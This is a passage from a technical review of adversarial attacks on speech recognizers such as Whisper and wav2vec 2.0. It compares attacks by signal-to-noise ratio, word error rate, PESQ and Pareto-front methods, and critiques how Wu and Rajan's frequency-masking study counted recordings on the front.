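| Correlation | SNR |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.7 dB |
| 0.97 | 12.0 dB |
| 0.98 | 13.8 dB |
| 0.99 | 16.9 dB |
| 0.995 | 20.0 dB |
| 0.999 | 27.0 dB |

The conversion assumes that the researchers compared waveforms, which fits their formula and the waveform plot that illustrates it. It also assumes that the noise is unrelated to the speech. This is reasonable because the attack starts from the original plus random noise and averages old candidates to make new ones, which leaves the speech at full strength. The SNR values are still approximate, because selection could make the noise slightly dependent on the speech and the correlation may vary widely between clips.

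An SNR of 12 to 14 dB is below Olivier and Raj's 20 dB threshold. The recordings in *TransferBreaker* (2026) have an SNR of 27 dB and a PESQ of 3.0, and their noise is a steady hiss that may be faintly audible in the pauses between words. At 14 dB, the noise has about 20 times as much power. Khare and colleagues also did not use a masking threshold to hide the noise, so it was probably easy to hear.

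Their listening tests mostly measured whether people still understood the words. In the 2018 version, 15 people each transcribed 15 altered clips, and their average error was close to zero. More than 80% reported that understanding the clips took no effort. The 2019 version had 27 listeners with 24 clips each, which should give 648 transcripts, but it still mentions 225 data points, apparently left over from the first test (15 × 15).

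The listeners' average error in 2019 was 1.5, three times DeepSpeech's 0.5 on the unaltered clips. If this is also a count, the listeners got about a quarter of the words wrong. The noise may not have caused these errors, since volunteers' recordings can be hard to understand even without it. Finding the cause would require a listening test of the unaltered clips, like the one Schönherr and colleagues ran.

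### Later attacks mostly fix the trade-off first

Searching for a whole front remained unusual. Most of the attacks from 2025 and 2026 discussed here fix a weight, a distortion budget or both before the search begins. *Attacking UTMOS* (2026) describes fixing a weight and fixing a budget as the two main approaches in white-box attacks. They suit such attacks because the attacker can compute how each sound sample affects a single combined score and adjust the recording accordingly, whereas a genetic algorithm works by trial and error.

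Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, add a sound-quality penalty with a weight of 1 to the attack's score. Sun and colleagues give their masking penalty a weight of 0.003. The two weights can't be compared as measures of concern for quality, because the penalties are on very different scales. Sun and colleagues add up the excess noise over every time frame and frequency, while Liao, Zhang and colleagues compare the altered recording's properties with those of the clean one. Sun and colleagues chose their weight after trying several values, in effect sampling a few points of the trade-off and keeping one.

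The weight can also change during the search. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, started with a masking weight of zero and raised it each time the attack produced the target text in all of more than 700 simulated rooms. Protopopov planned to reach 1, but the computation became too slow, and the published tests stop at 0.15. When played through a real loudspeaker, the attack had a WER against the target of 44% at a weight of zero and 9% at 0.15. This improvement may come from the longer search rather than the stricter penalty, because the first recording took one hour to compute and the second took 11.5. Protopopov reports that the perturbation still sounded like noise.

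A few researchers still searched for fronts. Ishida and Ono attacked a classifier of single-word commands, for which WER is not a useful measure. Their algorithm, MOEA/D, uses many weightings of the goals at once. It scores each candidate by its largest weighted shortfall from the best value found for each goal, rather than by a weighted sum. This can select compromises that no weighted sum would select. In the example above, the best values are six errors and a distortion of 1. P falls short by 5 and 0, Q by 3 and 3, and R by 0 and 5, so the algorithm selects Q at equal weights.

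Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, come closest to the 2018 approach. They attacked the smallest version of Whisper with a search that used non-dominated sorting and crowding distance, measuring similarity by PESQ and errors by the share of content words preserved in the transcript. One version of the search mixed noise into the waveform, and the other changed individual speech sounds inside a speech synthesizer. Ten listeners rated the technical quality of the first version's recordings at 1.24 out of 5 and the second's at 4.81, close to the 4.92 for unaltered synthetic speech. Both versions balanced the two goals in the same way, so the gap in quality came from the kind of change each could make.

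The listeners rated clarity and coherence but did not write down the words they heard. When Whisper transcribed "a pound of sugar" as "a town of Shubber", the synthesizer may have changed the sounds enough for people to mishear them too. The search stopped as soon as one recording had a PESQ of about 3.5 or more and lost at least half of its content words in transcription. It then used a fixed rule to choose one recording, so this attack, too, yields a single compromise between errors and similarity for each sentence.

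*OASIS* (2026) attacks text classifiers rather than speech recognizers. It uses NSGA-II to find a front of attack sequences, then chooses one with a formula. In *MORE*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) also call their speech attack multi-objective, but its two goals are transcription errors and longer output, not similarity.

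## Error curves at matched noise levels: tests across seven recognizers

When one attack causes more errors and another is quieter, researchers can compare them by holding one measure constant. They can allow every attack the same amount of noise and compare word error rates, or require the same success and compare how much noise each attack needs. Olivier and Raj did both in 2022, when most attack studies still tested only one or a few recognizers.

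### Fixing the noise or fixing the success

Olivier and Raj took their test speech from LibriSpeech test-clean, a set of clear English audiobook recordings. Two of the seven recognizers were encoder-decoders, in which an encoder turns the sound into an internal representation and a decoder turns that into text. One used Transformers and the other LSTMs, an older recurrent design. Olivier and Raj made two more by removing the decoders and reading the text directly from the encoders, a method called CTC. The other three were versions of wav2vec 2.0, a network trained first on untranscribed speech and then on transcribed speech.

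To fix the noise, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box untargeted attack. For a chosen SNR of s decibels, the perturbation d has to satisfy

||d|| ≤ ||x|| / 10^(s/20)

The attack takes 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the recognizer's error on the true text. The algorithm scales the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the limit. Repeating this for several values of s gives a curve of WER against SNR, which normally falls as the noise gets quieter. The curve matters most between 20 and 40 dB, since Olivier and Raj give 20 dB as a rough guide for acceptable noise and 30 to 40 dB for imperceptible noise.

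To fix the success, they used a targeted attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It minimizes

c × L + ||d||²

where L measures how far the recognizer is from the chosen text and c sets the weight of that goal. A separate cap limits the change to any single sound sample. Each time the attack succeeds, it lowers the cap and tries again with less noise. Olivier and Raj ran it for 5,000 steps on 100 recordings. For each recording, they picked whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the true text.

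The table gives their results for this attack and for an untargeted black-box genetic attack with an average SNR of 20 dB.

| Recognizer | Clean WER | Targeted: WER against chosen text | Targeted: SNR | Targeted: success rate | Genetic: WER against true text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.02% | 16.98% | 14 dB | 66% | 25.49% |
| LSTM encoder | 6.15% | 4.63% | 23 dB | 91% | 24.27% |
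| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.11% | 0% | 37 dB | 100% | 21.60% |
| Transformer encoder | 5.88% | 0% | 40 dB | 100% | 20.63% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.27% | 0% | 35 dB | 100% | 13.19% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.53% | 0% | 35 dB | 100% | 16.63% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.85% | 0% | 32 dB | 100% | 11.08% |

On the Transformer encoder-decoder, the targeted attack reached a WER of 0% at 37 dB. On the LSTM version, the WER was still 16.98% at 14 dB, even though the perturbation had about 200 times as much relative power, and the attack produced the exact target for only 66% of the recordings. The attack did worse on both measures against the LSTM recognizer, which was therefore harder to attack in this way.

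The five recognizers on which the attack always succeeded can be ranked by noise alone. The Transformer encoder needed the least noise, at an SNR of 40 dB, and the large wav2vec 2.0 needed the most, at 32 dB. The two LSTM recognizers have to be compared by both SNR and success rate, because the attack never reached the success rate that the comparison was meant to hold constant.

### The ranking of recognizers depends on the attack

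Under PGD, the Transformers had lower WERs than the LSTMs at the same noise level, so they were harder to attack. The targeted attack gave the opposite order. Olivier and Raj found this hard to explain and recommended testing new attacks on several recognizers and new recognizers against several attacks.

The genetic attack also gives a different ranking of the recognizers than the targeted one. The LSTM encoder-decoder was the hardest to push toward a chosen sentence, but the genetic attack raised its WER by 20 points, more than that of any other recognizer. This is possibly because the genetic attack is untargeted and only has to disrupt the transcript, while a targeted attack has to control every word.

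Encoder-decoders were harder to attack than their encoders alone under both PGD and the targeted attack. Olivier and Raj suspect that the encoder-decoders are less robust than this result suggests. In a deeper network, the direction an attack computes for its next step can be misleading, so the attack may fail even though a small, effective perturbation exists. A low WER at a given SNR would then be due to the attack's weak search. As support, they cite the targeted attack's complete success on the Transformer encoder-decoder, since that attack copes especially well with such difficulties.

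WER also depends on which recognizer the attacker uses to build the perturbation. At 25 dB, PGD perturbations built on the LSTM encoder produced a WER of 121% on the LSTM encoder-decoder, which contains the same encoder. Perturbations built on the Transformer encoder produced a WER of only 14.13% on that encoder-decoder.

### The Kenansville attack

Olivier and Raj also drew error curves for an attack that removes sound instead of adding it. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* as a way for dissidents to avoid automated phone surveillance. The attack is called Kenansville because a recognizer transcribed "no evil" as the name of that Florida town.

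The attack splits a recording into its frequency components, deletes those below a certain strength and rebuilds the sound from the rest. If the recognizer still transcribes the result correctly, the attack deletes more, and if not, it restores some. It searches for the smallest deletion that causes an error, using at most 15 queries and no knowledge of the recognizer's internals.

The perturbation is the deleted sound with its sign reversed. If the deleted components held a share p of the recording's energy, then

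SNR = −10 log10(p)

so deleting 1% of the energy gives 20 dB and deleting 10% gives 10 dB.

Abdullah and colleagues tested the attack on recordings of 1,000 common English words. The attack eventually made every recognizer mistranscribe at least 85% of them while, in their judgment, people could still understand the audio. Olivier and Raj found that on LibriSpeech the attack barely raised WER at SNRs above 20 dB, and that the changes were easy to hear below 20 dB.

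They give two reasons why the results are hard to compare. The first is that the original study measured distortion by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the original and altered samples. This measure depends on volume. Halving the amplitude of both the speech and the perturbation cuts the mean squared error to a quarter but leaves SNR unchanged, so converting one to the other requires knowing the loudness of each recording.

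The second reason is that the examples Abdullah and colleagues published started from recordings of lower quality than LibriSpeech, and the attack may work best on speech that is already difficult to recognize. Testing on single words probably also helped the attack. A single word gives the recognizer no context, and one mistake counts as complete success, whereas one mistake in a twenty-word sentence adds only five points to the WER.

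### When two curves cross

Comparing attacks at one noise level is safe if one attack causes more errors at every level. That attack also needs less noise to reach any given WER, provided that both curves fall steadily as the noise gets quieter. If the curves cross, which attack causes more errors depends on the noise level. Two invented untargeted attacks, J and K, illustrate this.

| SNR | WER, attack J | WER, attack K |
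|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 12% | 5% |
| 30 dB | 35% | 20% |
| 20 dB | 50% | 65% |
| 10 dB | 60% | 100% |

J leads by 15 points at 30 dB, and K leads by 15 points at 20 dB. Straight lines between the measured points cross at 25 dB. Two accurate studies, one at 30 dB and the other at 20 dB, would therefore make opposite recommendations.

Which attack is quieter at a fixed WER also depends on the WER chosen. To reach 30%, J needs an SNR of about 32 dB and K about 28 dB, so J is quieter. To reach 50%, J needs 20 dB and K about 23 dB, so K is quieter. Averaging WER over noise levels has a similar problem, because the ranking depends on which levels are included. K has the higher average over all four levels, at 47.5% against 39%, but without the 10 dB level J is higher, at 32% against 30%.

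Curves for different recognizers can also cross. Abdullah and colleagues tested a second version of their attack, which splits each recording into patterns found in that recording rather than into fixed frequencies. Against this version, Sphinx, an older recognizer that relies little on neural networks, outperformed all the others only as distortion approached the highest level at which the researchers considered the speech understandable.

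In Olivier and Raj's results, two error curves cross because of errors on clean speech. The researchers used a wav2vec 2.0 network that had not yet been trained to transcribe, and built perturbations that pushed its internal representation of the speech as far as possible from the original. They tested the altered recordings on all seven recognizers.

| Recognizer | Clean WER | WER at 30 dB | WER at 20 dB |
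|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.11% | 4.13% | 8.43% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.85% | 3.40% | 9.95% |

The Transformer has a higher WER than the large wav2vec 2.0 at 30 dB and a lower one at 20 dB. The attack raised the Transformer's WER by 0.02 points at 30 dB and 4.32 points at 20 dB, compared with 0.55 and 7.10 points for wav2vec 2.0. Measured by this increase (ΔWER), the Transformer is more resistant at both levels, and the ΔWER curves do not cross between them. Wav2vec 2.0 has the lower WER at 30 dB only because it makes fewer mistakes on clean speech.

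### Whisper and other recent recognizers

Later in 2022, the same researchers attacked Whisper in *There is more than one kind of robustness*. Perturbations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 to 45 dB dramatically degraded its transcripts or made it output a chosen sentence. At those levels, the speech has between 3,000 and 32,000 times the power of the perturbation, so the noise is within the range they consider imperceptible, or quieter. They could also degrade the multilingual versions very easily by making Whisper misidentify the language.

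Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, ran Olivier and Raj's PGD code on newer recognizers at 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. They averaged the increase in WER over the four levels and two datasets, LibriSpeech and a collection of TED talks. The table gives these average increases, in points, for four of the recognizers. HuBERT is an encoder-only recognizer similar to wav2vec 2.0.

| Recognizer | LibriSpeech | TED talks | Average |
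|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 44.3 | 17.9 | 31.1 |
| HuBERT XL | 54.4 | 19.1 | 36.8 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.6 | 63.6 | 53.6 |
| Whisper base | 96.7 | 80.3 | 88.5 |

On average, wav2vec 2.0 large is much more resistant than Whisper large-v2, but the gap comes entirely from the TED talks. On LibriSpeech alone, Whisper is slightly ahead. Nvidia's Canary recognizer averages 61.7 points, but that average covers only LibriSpeech, so it is not comparable with the others.

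Shah and colleagues conclude that encoder-only recognizers resist these attacks better than encoder-decoders, the reverse of the 2022 finding. The 2022 comparison was better controlled, because each encoder-decoder shared its encoder with the encoder-only version. The newer recognizers also differ in size and training data, and size seems to matter. On LibriSpeech, Whisper's increase fell from 96.7 points for base to 71.1 for small, 51.9 for medium and 43.6 for large-v2.

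In 2026, Pizarro and colleagues used the same code to compare noise levels at equal attack success instead. Besides the recurrent recognizer and the Transformer compared in the first section, they ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on Whisper and on a recognizer built on wav2vec 2.0. At standard precision, the attack again produced every chosen sentence. The segmental SNR was 18.5 dB for wav2vec 2.0 and 26.4 dB for Whisper, between the recurrent recognizer's 13.3 dB and the Transformer's 28.4 dB. These figures can't be compared directly with the plain SNRs from 2022, but the recurrent design was again the hardest to control.

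When Pizarro and colleagues trained and ran Whisper at a lower numerical precision, the attack's noise was quieter relative to the speech, with segmental SNR rising to 31.9 dB. But the attack was also less accurate than at the higher precision. It missed the chosen sentence in 8 of the 100 recordings and had a WER of 10.4%.

The most recent of these measurements, from October 2026, are for untargeted attacks at 27 dB, where the perturbation has about 1/500 of the speech's power. *TransferBreaker* gives the WER of four public recognizers on volunteers' recordings in three languages, before and after a white-box attack. Meta's MMS recognizer covers more than 1,000 languages.

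| Recognizer | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15% → 118% | 22% → 148% | 38% → 164% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 13% → 128% | 17% → 159% | 37% → 158% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 19% → 102% | 30% → 117% | 35% → 125% |
| MMS | 13% → 105% | 20% → 171% | 34% → 136% |

Every WER under attack is above 100%. The recognizer with the highest WER is Whisper large-v3-turbo, MMS or Whisper medium, depending on the language. These differences deserve little weight, because a recognizer with 171 errors per 100 words may just have inserted more words than one with 105.

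Olivier and Raj warned in 2022 that private recognizers built on public ones could inherit their weaknesses, and the 2026 results support this. The researchers trained the four public recognizers further on each language, then attacked the new versions with perturbations built using only the public originals. Average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

Their defense, which trains the recognizer on altered recordings, lowered the figure to 27.8%. How well it works depends on what the attacker knows. For the defended Polish version of Whisper medium, WER at 27 dB was 24.2% when the attacker had only the public recognizer, 44.1% when the attacker trained an imitation of the defended one, and 57.5% when the attacker had full access to the defended one. An error curve for a defended recognizer should therefore be labeled with the attacker's access as well as the noise level.

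The researchers also compared eight attacks at 27 dB, built on the public recognizers and tested on the defended ones. A 1,000-step PGD attack was the weakest on the Polish version of Whisper medium (22.5% WER) and the strongest on the Portuguese version (25.3%). The best and worst attacks differed by less than four percentage points on each version, so the ranking may not be meaningful.

There is still no standard noise level. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026), which tests speech classifiers rather than transcription, uses an SNR of 30 dB. It also adds an attack based on a model of hearing, because SNR does not guarantee that listeners will not notice the noise. Liao and colleagues instead chose the attack settings that gave the highest WER while keeping predicted speech quality above a fixed minimum.

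## Counting attacks on the Pareto front: the frequency-masking study

Error curves work for attacks whose noise level the researcher can set in advance. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan instead scored each altered recording on word error rate and audio similarity, plotted the recordings together, and counted how many from each attack method were on the Pareto front. The study first appeared in December 2021, and a peer-reviewed version followed at a software engineering conference a year later. It is the clearest use of a Pareto front to compare attacks on speech recognizers, but counting front members has weaknesses that change some of the study's results.

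### What the study compared

The attack is black-box and untargeted. Like Schönherr and colleagues, Wu and Rajan used a model of human hearing to find masked sound. They tried three ways of altering it, labeled GL, OP and DE.

The study also tested three ways of choosing which short frames of the recording to alter. "All" alters every frame. "Important" alters only the frames that most affect the transcript, which the attack finds by querying the recognizer many times. "Random" alters frames picked by chance. Altering fewer frames leaves more of the original recording intact but gives the attack fewer places to cause an error.

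The test recordings were 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech and 200 from Common Voice. DeepSpeech, Sphinx and Google's speech service transcribed them. The researchers measured errors by WER and similarity by PESQ. The peer-reviewed version also reports how often a defense system detected the attacks.

### Why significance tests did not name a winner

Wu and Rajan tested each measure separately, using an analysis of variance, which checks whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would explain, and then Tukey's test, which identifies the pairs of groups that differ. These tests can show that one frame choice causes more errors than another, or that its recordings sound closer to the originals.

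The frequency-masking study could not establish which frame choice was best, because the two measures ranked All differently. All had the highest word error rate (WER), which is best for an attack, but also the lowest audio similarity, which is worst. Testing more clips would have made both differences more certain without resolving this conflict.

Testing each goal separately can also mislead when the tests agree. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (Li, Chen and Yao, 2020) reviewed 95 software engineering studies that search for trade-offs and found that many compare methods by their average on each goal. In its example, where lower values are better, one set of solutions averages 5 on each of two goals and another averages 4. The second set looks better, but each of its solutions is dominated by one in the first set. The first set's averages are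 worse only because it also contains some extreme solutions, which a user could ignore.

This warning applies when the user can pick any solution from the set. An attacker who wants to disrupt a particular recording can't use an altered version of a different one. For attacks on a fixed collection of clips, averages are therefore more meaningful than in Li and colleagues' example, and a front that mixes clips is less meaningful.

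### The counts

Wu and Rajan's Pareto fronts cover the Common Voice clips transcribed by DeepSpeech, one of the study's six combinations of dataset and recognizer.

| Comparison | Version | Recordings on the front | Share of the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame choice | Important | 25 | 61% |
| | Random | 15 | 37% |
| | All | 1 | 2% |
| Alteration method | DE | 28 | 72% |
| | OP | 10 | 26% |
| | GL | 1 | 3% |

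By this count, Important is the best way to choose frames and DE is the best way to alter them. All, which caused the most errors on average, has only one recording on the front. Wu and Rajan concluded more generally that their attacks carried over between recognizers, were hard for the defense system to detect, and changed transcripts significantly while sounding similar to the original recordings.

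The two counts rank frame choices and alteration methods separately, so they do not show that Important with DE is the best of the nine combinations. An alteration that works well on average may work better with some frame choices than with others.

Li and colleagues recommend pooling all the solutions and then measuring each method's share of the combined front, which is effectively what Wu and Rajan did. If one method matches or beats every recording of another, this share can never rank the second method higher. Li and colleagues advise against finding each method's front separately and comparing the sizes, because a method's own front can be large even if another method dominates every point on it.

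The lead of Important over Random is small enough to be chance. If each of their 40 front members were equally likely to come from either, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time. For DE and OP, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 10 would occur only about 0.5% of the time. These figures are rough because recordings on a front are not independent, as one very good recording can push several others off it. A better check would be to resample the 200 clips with replacement many times, recompute the front each time, and count how often the order changes.

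### An easy clip can dominate a hard one

Some clips are easier to attack than others. The speaker can be mumbling, or the recording can be so noisy that a slight change causes a recognition error. When a Pareto front is computed across several clips, attacks on easy clips are compared with attacks on hard ones. Two hypothetical methods, X and Y, illustrate the effect.

| Clip | Method | PESQ | WER |
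|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | X | 3.9 | 70% |
| Easy | Y | 3.7 | 80% |
| Hard | X | 3.2 | 20% |
| Hard | Y | 3.4 | 30% |

Y dominates X on the hard clip, while neither dominates the other on the easy clip. But when the two clips are combined into one front, both recordings of the easy clip dominate both recordings of the hard one. Each method then has one recording on the front, so the count is a tie and doesn't reflect Y's advantage on the hard clip.

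Most of Wu and Rajan's clips had no effect on their counts either. The 41 recordings on the frame-choice front come from at most 41 of the 200 clips, so at least 159 clips have no recording on it, and leaving them out would not have changed the count. For the alteration methods, at least 161 clips had no effect on the count.

One fix is to build a separate front for each clip, using only the altered versions of that clip, and count how often each method appears on these fronts. In the example, Y is on the front for both clips and X for one. Every clip then contributes to the count, and results on an easy clip can no longer obscure those on a hard one.

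Another approach is to give each method a single point based on the whole test set. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that classify images, compare questions or write computer code. It combines four kinds of alteration, such as blur and brightness, at six levels each, including zero, which gives 6⁴, or 1,296, settings. For each setting, it alters the entire test set (10,000 images in one case) and measures the drop in the model's performance and the similarity of the altered inputs to the originals. A setting can therefore get onto the front only by doing well on the test set as a whole.

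Applying this to Wu and Rajan's study would put All on the front, because it has the highest average WER and so no other frame choice can dominate it. All has only one front member in the published count, so it rarely produced the best individual recordings. It may still suit someone who wants as many errors as possible across a whole collection and can accept lower similarity.

Averages, however, hide differences between clips. A method that gives half the clips a PESQ of 4.5 and the other half 2.5 has the same average as one that gives every clip 3.5. A front for each clip would show the difference, so the two repairs work best together.

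### A nearly unchanged file is always on the front

The unchanged file in the first section was on the front despite being useless. A recording that an attack barely changed can also be on the front, so a method that often does almost nothing could get more recordings onto it.

Li and colleagues describe the same problem in software testing, where the goals are to run as much of a program's code as possible and to do it quickly. One set of solutions includes running no tests, which takes no time. That set scores better than a second set on eight common measures, including the number of solutions on its front (five against four). But someone who needs to test all the code would prefer the second set, which does so in 450 units of time rather than 500. They recommend removing solutions that nobody would want before comparing the sets.

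For an untargeted attack, this means removing recordings that cause no new errors. If Wu and Rajan measured WER against the recognizer's own transcript of the unaltered clip, the repair would hardly change their counts. All recordings without new errors would have a WER of 0%, so only the one with the highest PESQ could be on the front, apart from exact ties. It would dominate only other recordings with a WER of 0%, so removing them all would not let anything else onto the front. Important would still lead Random by at least nine.

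If they measured WER against the true text, the problem could be much larger. Suppose DeepSpeech gets half the words in a clip wrong before any attack. An almost untouched copy might have a PESQ of 4.4 and a WER of 50%. It would dominate every recording with a lower PESQ and a WER of 50% or less, including attacks that caused real damage to clear clips. Using the change in WER would fix this, because the untouched copy would score zero.

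A filter can also remove recordings that sound too bad to be useful. The cutoff could be a PESQ of 3.0, Wu and Rajan's threshold for good quality. A recording that dominates another has a PESQ at least as high, so if the dominated recording passes the filter, the one that dominates it passes too. The filter can therefore remove members of the front but never add any, and it is enough to count the members of the published front with a PESQ of at least 3.0.

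### Crowding, ties and short sentences

Counting recordings on the front gives ten nearly identical trade-offs ten times the weight of one. Suppose one method has ten recordings there, with PESQs between 4.0 and 4.1 and WERs from 10% to 19%. Another has two, one with a PESQ of 3.6 and a WER of 60%, the other with a PESQ of 3.1 and a WER of 100%. The first method wins ten to two, although its recordings give an attacker practically one weak option. Important's lead of ten over Random could come from a cluster like this.

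Li and colleagues mention measures that deal with clusters by dividing the plot into cells and counting how many a set of solutions occupies. With cells half a PESQ point wide and 25 WER points high, the first method occupies one cell and the second occupies two. The count depends on the cell size, so researchers should choose that size before they see the data. Measuring the area under each front avoids cells but requires other choices.

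The number of different WERs also limits the count. Two recordings on the front can't have the same WER unless they have the same PESQ, since the one with the higher PESQ would dominate the other. In a six-word sentence, the only possible WERs up to 100% are 0%, 17%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83% and 100%. If a method gives many short clips a WER of exactly 100%, only those with the highest PESQ can be on the front. This may be one reason All had so few members despite its high average WER.

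The limit also makes the published total look surprisingly high. A front of 41 different points needs 41 different WERs, but sentences of up to ten words allow only 33 values from 0% to 100%. The front must therefore include longer sentences, WERs above 100% or exact duplicates, unless the researchers used a looser rule that keeps some ties, in which one recording dominates another only if it is better on both measures. Under that rule, three recordings with a PESQ of 3.8, 3.6 and 3.3 and WERs of 50%, 50% and 60% would all be on the front, while the usual rule drops the second. Because short sentences produce many ties, anyone repeating the count should state which rule they use.

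Chance alone would also give a much shorter front. If each of the 200 clips contributed one recording for each frame choice, the plot would have 600 points. Sort them from the highest PESQ to the lowest. If PESQ and WER were unrelated, the k-th recording would have a 1/k chance of having the highest WER so far, which is what puts it on the front. The expected number of members would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/600 ≈ 7

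and ties in WER would lower it further. A front several times longer suggests that recordings with more errors tended to have clearly lower similarity, or that the count includes ties. In either case, the length of a front does not measure the quality of the attacks on it. A strong conflict between the two measures makes it longer even when every attack is mediocre.

Longer recordings would give finer WERs, and the study already had 1,000 clips of longer sentences from LibriSpeech. Character error rate, which applies the WER formula to letters instead of words, would separate many of the recordings that now tie, although a misspelled word may matter less to an attacker than a replaced one. Scoring each method over the whole test set would also solve the problem, because an average over 200 clips can take far more values than the WER of a single six-word sentence.

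### The cost of finding Important frames

The Pareto front does not show how much effort an attack takes. Finding the Important frames took many queries and raised the attack time from about 3.5 seconds to about 155 seconds. In that time, an attacker could try about 44 random selections of frames.

This makes the comparison with Random unfair, because Random had only one try. Suppose a random selection has just a 5% chance of doing as well as the Important frames on a given clip. The chance that at least one of 44 independent selections does so is

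1 − 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 90%

An attacker who could check the transcript after each try would therefore usually match the slower method. But the 5% is invented, and the published counts don't show the real rate. If random selections almost never did that well, Important would keep its lead.

Adding time as a third measure would not help much. Every Random recording would be faster to make than every Important one, so Important could never dominate Random, whatever their WER and similarity. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of queries, keep each method's best result for each clip and then compare WER and similarity. Time and queries need separate limits, because an attack that makes more queries does not always take longer. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues found that their attack through a speech synthesizer took almost the same time per successful recording as an older attack, SMACK,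 which queried the recognizer nearly 17 times as often.

Important might still outperform Random if both were allowed the same effort, but a lead of 25 to 15 on one dataset and one recognizer is not enough to show it. The case for DE is stronger because its lead is larger and does not depend on a laborious search for frames, though it still needs a comparison within clips. None of these objections affects the finding that All causes the most errors and changes the sound most, because that finding does not rely on the front.

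### What later studies kept

Later researchers used the Pareto front mainly for searching, and none of the later speech attacks discussed here ranks methods by counting recordings on a shared front. *ASTER* (2023), which tests how well recognizers handle stuttered speech, uses a front to choose which altered recordings to develop further. It looks for realistic recordings on which recognizers disagree, since disagreement suggests that at least one of them made an avoidable mistake.

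Wilbrand Peña and colleagues take only one recording from each sentence's front and compare attacks by success rate, listener ratings and resources used. The success rates were almost the same, at 98% for the synthesizer attack, 99% for the version that mixes noise into the waveform, and 100% for both SMACK and a white-box attack. Only the listener ratings differed clearly between the first two. Taking one recording per front avoids counting near-duplicates, but it evaluates only the compromise that the selection rule picked.

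Others did without a front. Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, evolved a single pattern of short noise bursts to disrupt any recording, such as a ship's radio message. They knew the work of Khare and colleagues but combined the two goals into one score:

score = character error rate − 10 × penalty for loud noise

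The penalty is zero until the noise's average energy exceeds a set fraction of the speech's. If that fraction is 50%, noise at 10% and noise at 45% both go unpenalized, so the search doesn't favor the quieter one. A Pareto front would have kept both if the louder noise caused more errors. *TransferBreaker*, which fixes the noise level, and Liao and colleagues, who set a minimum quality, also compare attacks without a front.

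*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026), a paper on image attacks, offers a middle way. It compares four attacks at two slices through their trade-off curves, one at an equal distortion budget and the other at an equal success rate of about 50%, much as Olivier and Raj did for speech. According to the paper, the second comparison is more useful in practice because attacks differ in how well they carry over to models they were not built on. For speech, each slice would compare the methods on the same clips, and crowding elsewhere on the front would not affect the result.

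Even a repaired count measures only one property of a front. *A Novel Pareto-optimal Ranking Method for Comparing Multi-objective Optimization Algorithms* (2024) describes four families of measures: the number of undominated solutions, their closeness to the best possible front, their spread along it, and combinations of closeness and spread. It also notes that different measures can rank the same methods differently. Li and colleagues generally prefer hypervolume, the area between a front and a chosen worst acceptable point, because it also reflects how far one method outperforms another.

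## Other ways to compare fronts, worked on published results

Researchers can also compare fronts by area, by how much of one front another covers, or by what each attack achieves on a given share of recordings. Wu and Rajan published average scores for the 200 Common Voice clips as well as plots of single recordings, and the averages are enough to work through most of these methods. Their table includes the OP attack, which raises masked sounds to the masking threshold, the DE attack, which deletes them, and the Kenansville attack.

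| Attack | PESQ | WER, DeepSpeech | WER, Sphinx | WER, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE, Important frames | 4.29 | 39% | 40% | 36% |
| OP, Important frames | 3.93 | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| OP, All frames | 3.22 | 44% | 47% | 40% |
| DE, All frames | 3.13 | 44% | 50% | 38% |
| Kenansville | 3.12 | 39% | 44% | 14% |

### The front on each recognizer

The rows run from the highest PESQ to the lowest, so an attack is on the front if its WER exceeds every WER above it. On DeepSpeech, the front consists of DE-Important, which has the highest PESQ; OP-Important, with a WER of 41%; and OP-All, with 44%. DE-All has the same WER as OP-All but a slightly lower PESQ, so OP-All dominates it. Kenansville's WER of 39% is too low for it to be on the front.

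On Sphinx, DE-All has the highest WER, at 50%, and the front grows to four attacks. On Google's recognizer, DE-All is off the front again because OP-Important has both a higher WER and a much higher PESQ. An attacker would therefore have a reason to use DE-All against Sphinx but not against Google.

Rounding may be why DE-All is not on the front for DeepSpeech. Two WERs that both round to 44% can differ by almost a percentage point, and DE-All would be on the front if its exact WER were the higher of the two.

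Kenansville is never on the front. Wu and Rajan conclude that OP and DE beat it on every measure, but on Sphinx only the All versions do. The Important versions sound closer to the original than Kenansville but cause fewer errors, so they don't dominate it.

### Hypervolume

The hypervolume of a front is the total area that a set of rectangles covers, counting overlaps once. Each attack has one rectangle, with one corner at the attack's scores and the opposite corner at the worst acceptable point.

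For two attacks that don't dominate each other, let the first have the higher PESQ, P₁, and the lower WER, W₁. Let the second have P₂ and W₂, and let the worst acceptable point be (p, w). If both attacks are better than this point on both measures, then

hypervolume = (P₁ − p)(W₁ − w) + (P₂ − p)(W₂ − W₁)

The OP pair consists of OP-Important and OP-All, and the DE pair of the two DE attacks. With WER as a fraction and the worst acceptable point at a PESQ of 3.0 and a WER of 0, their scores on DeepSpeech are

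OP: 0.93 × 0.41 + 0.22 × 0.03 = 0.388

DE: 1.29 × 0.39 + 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.510

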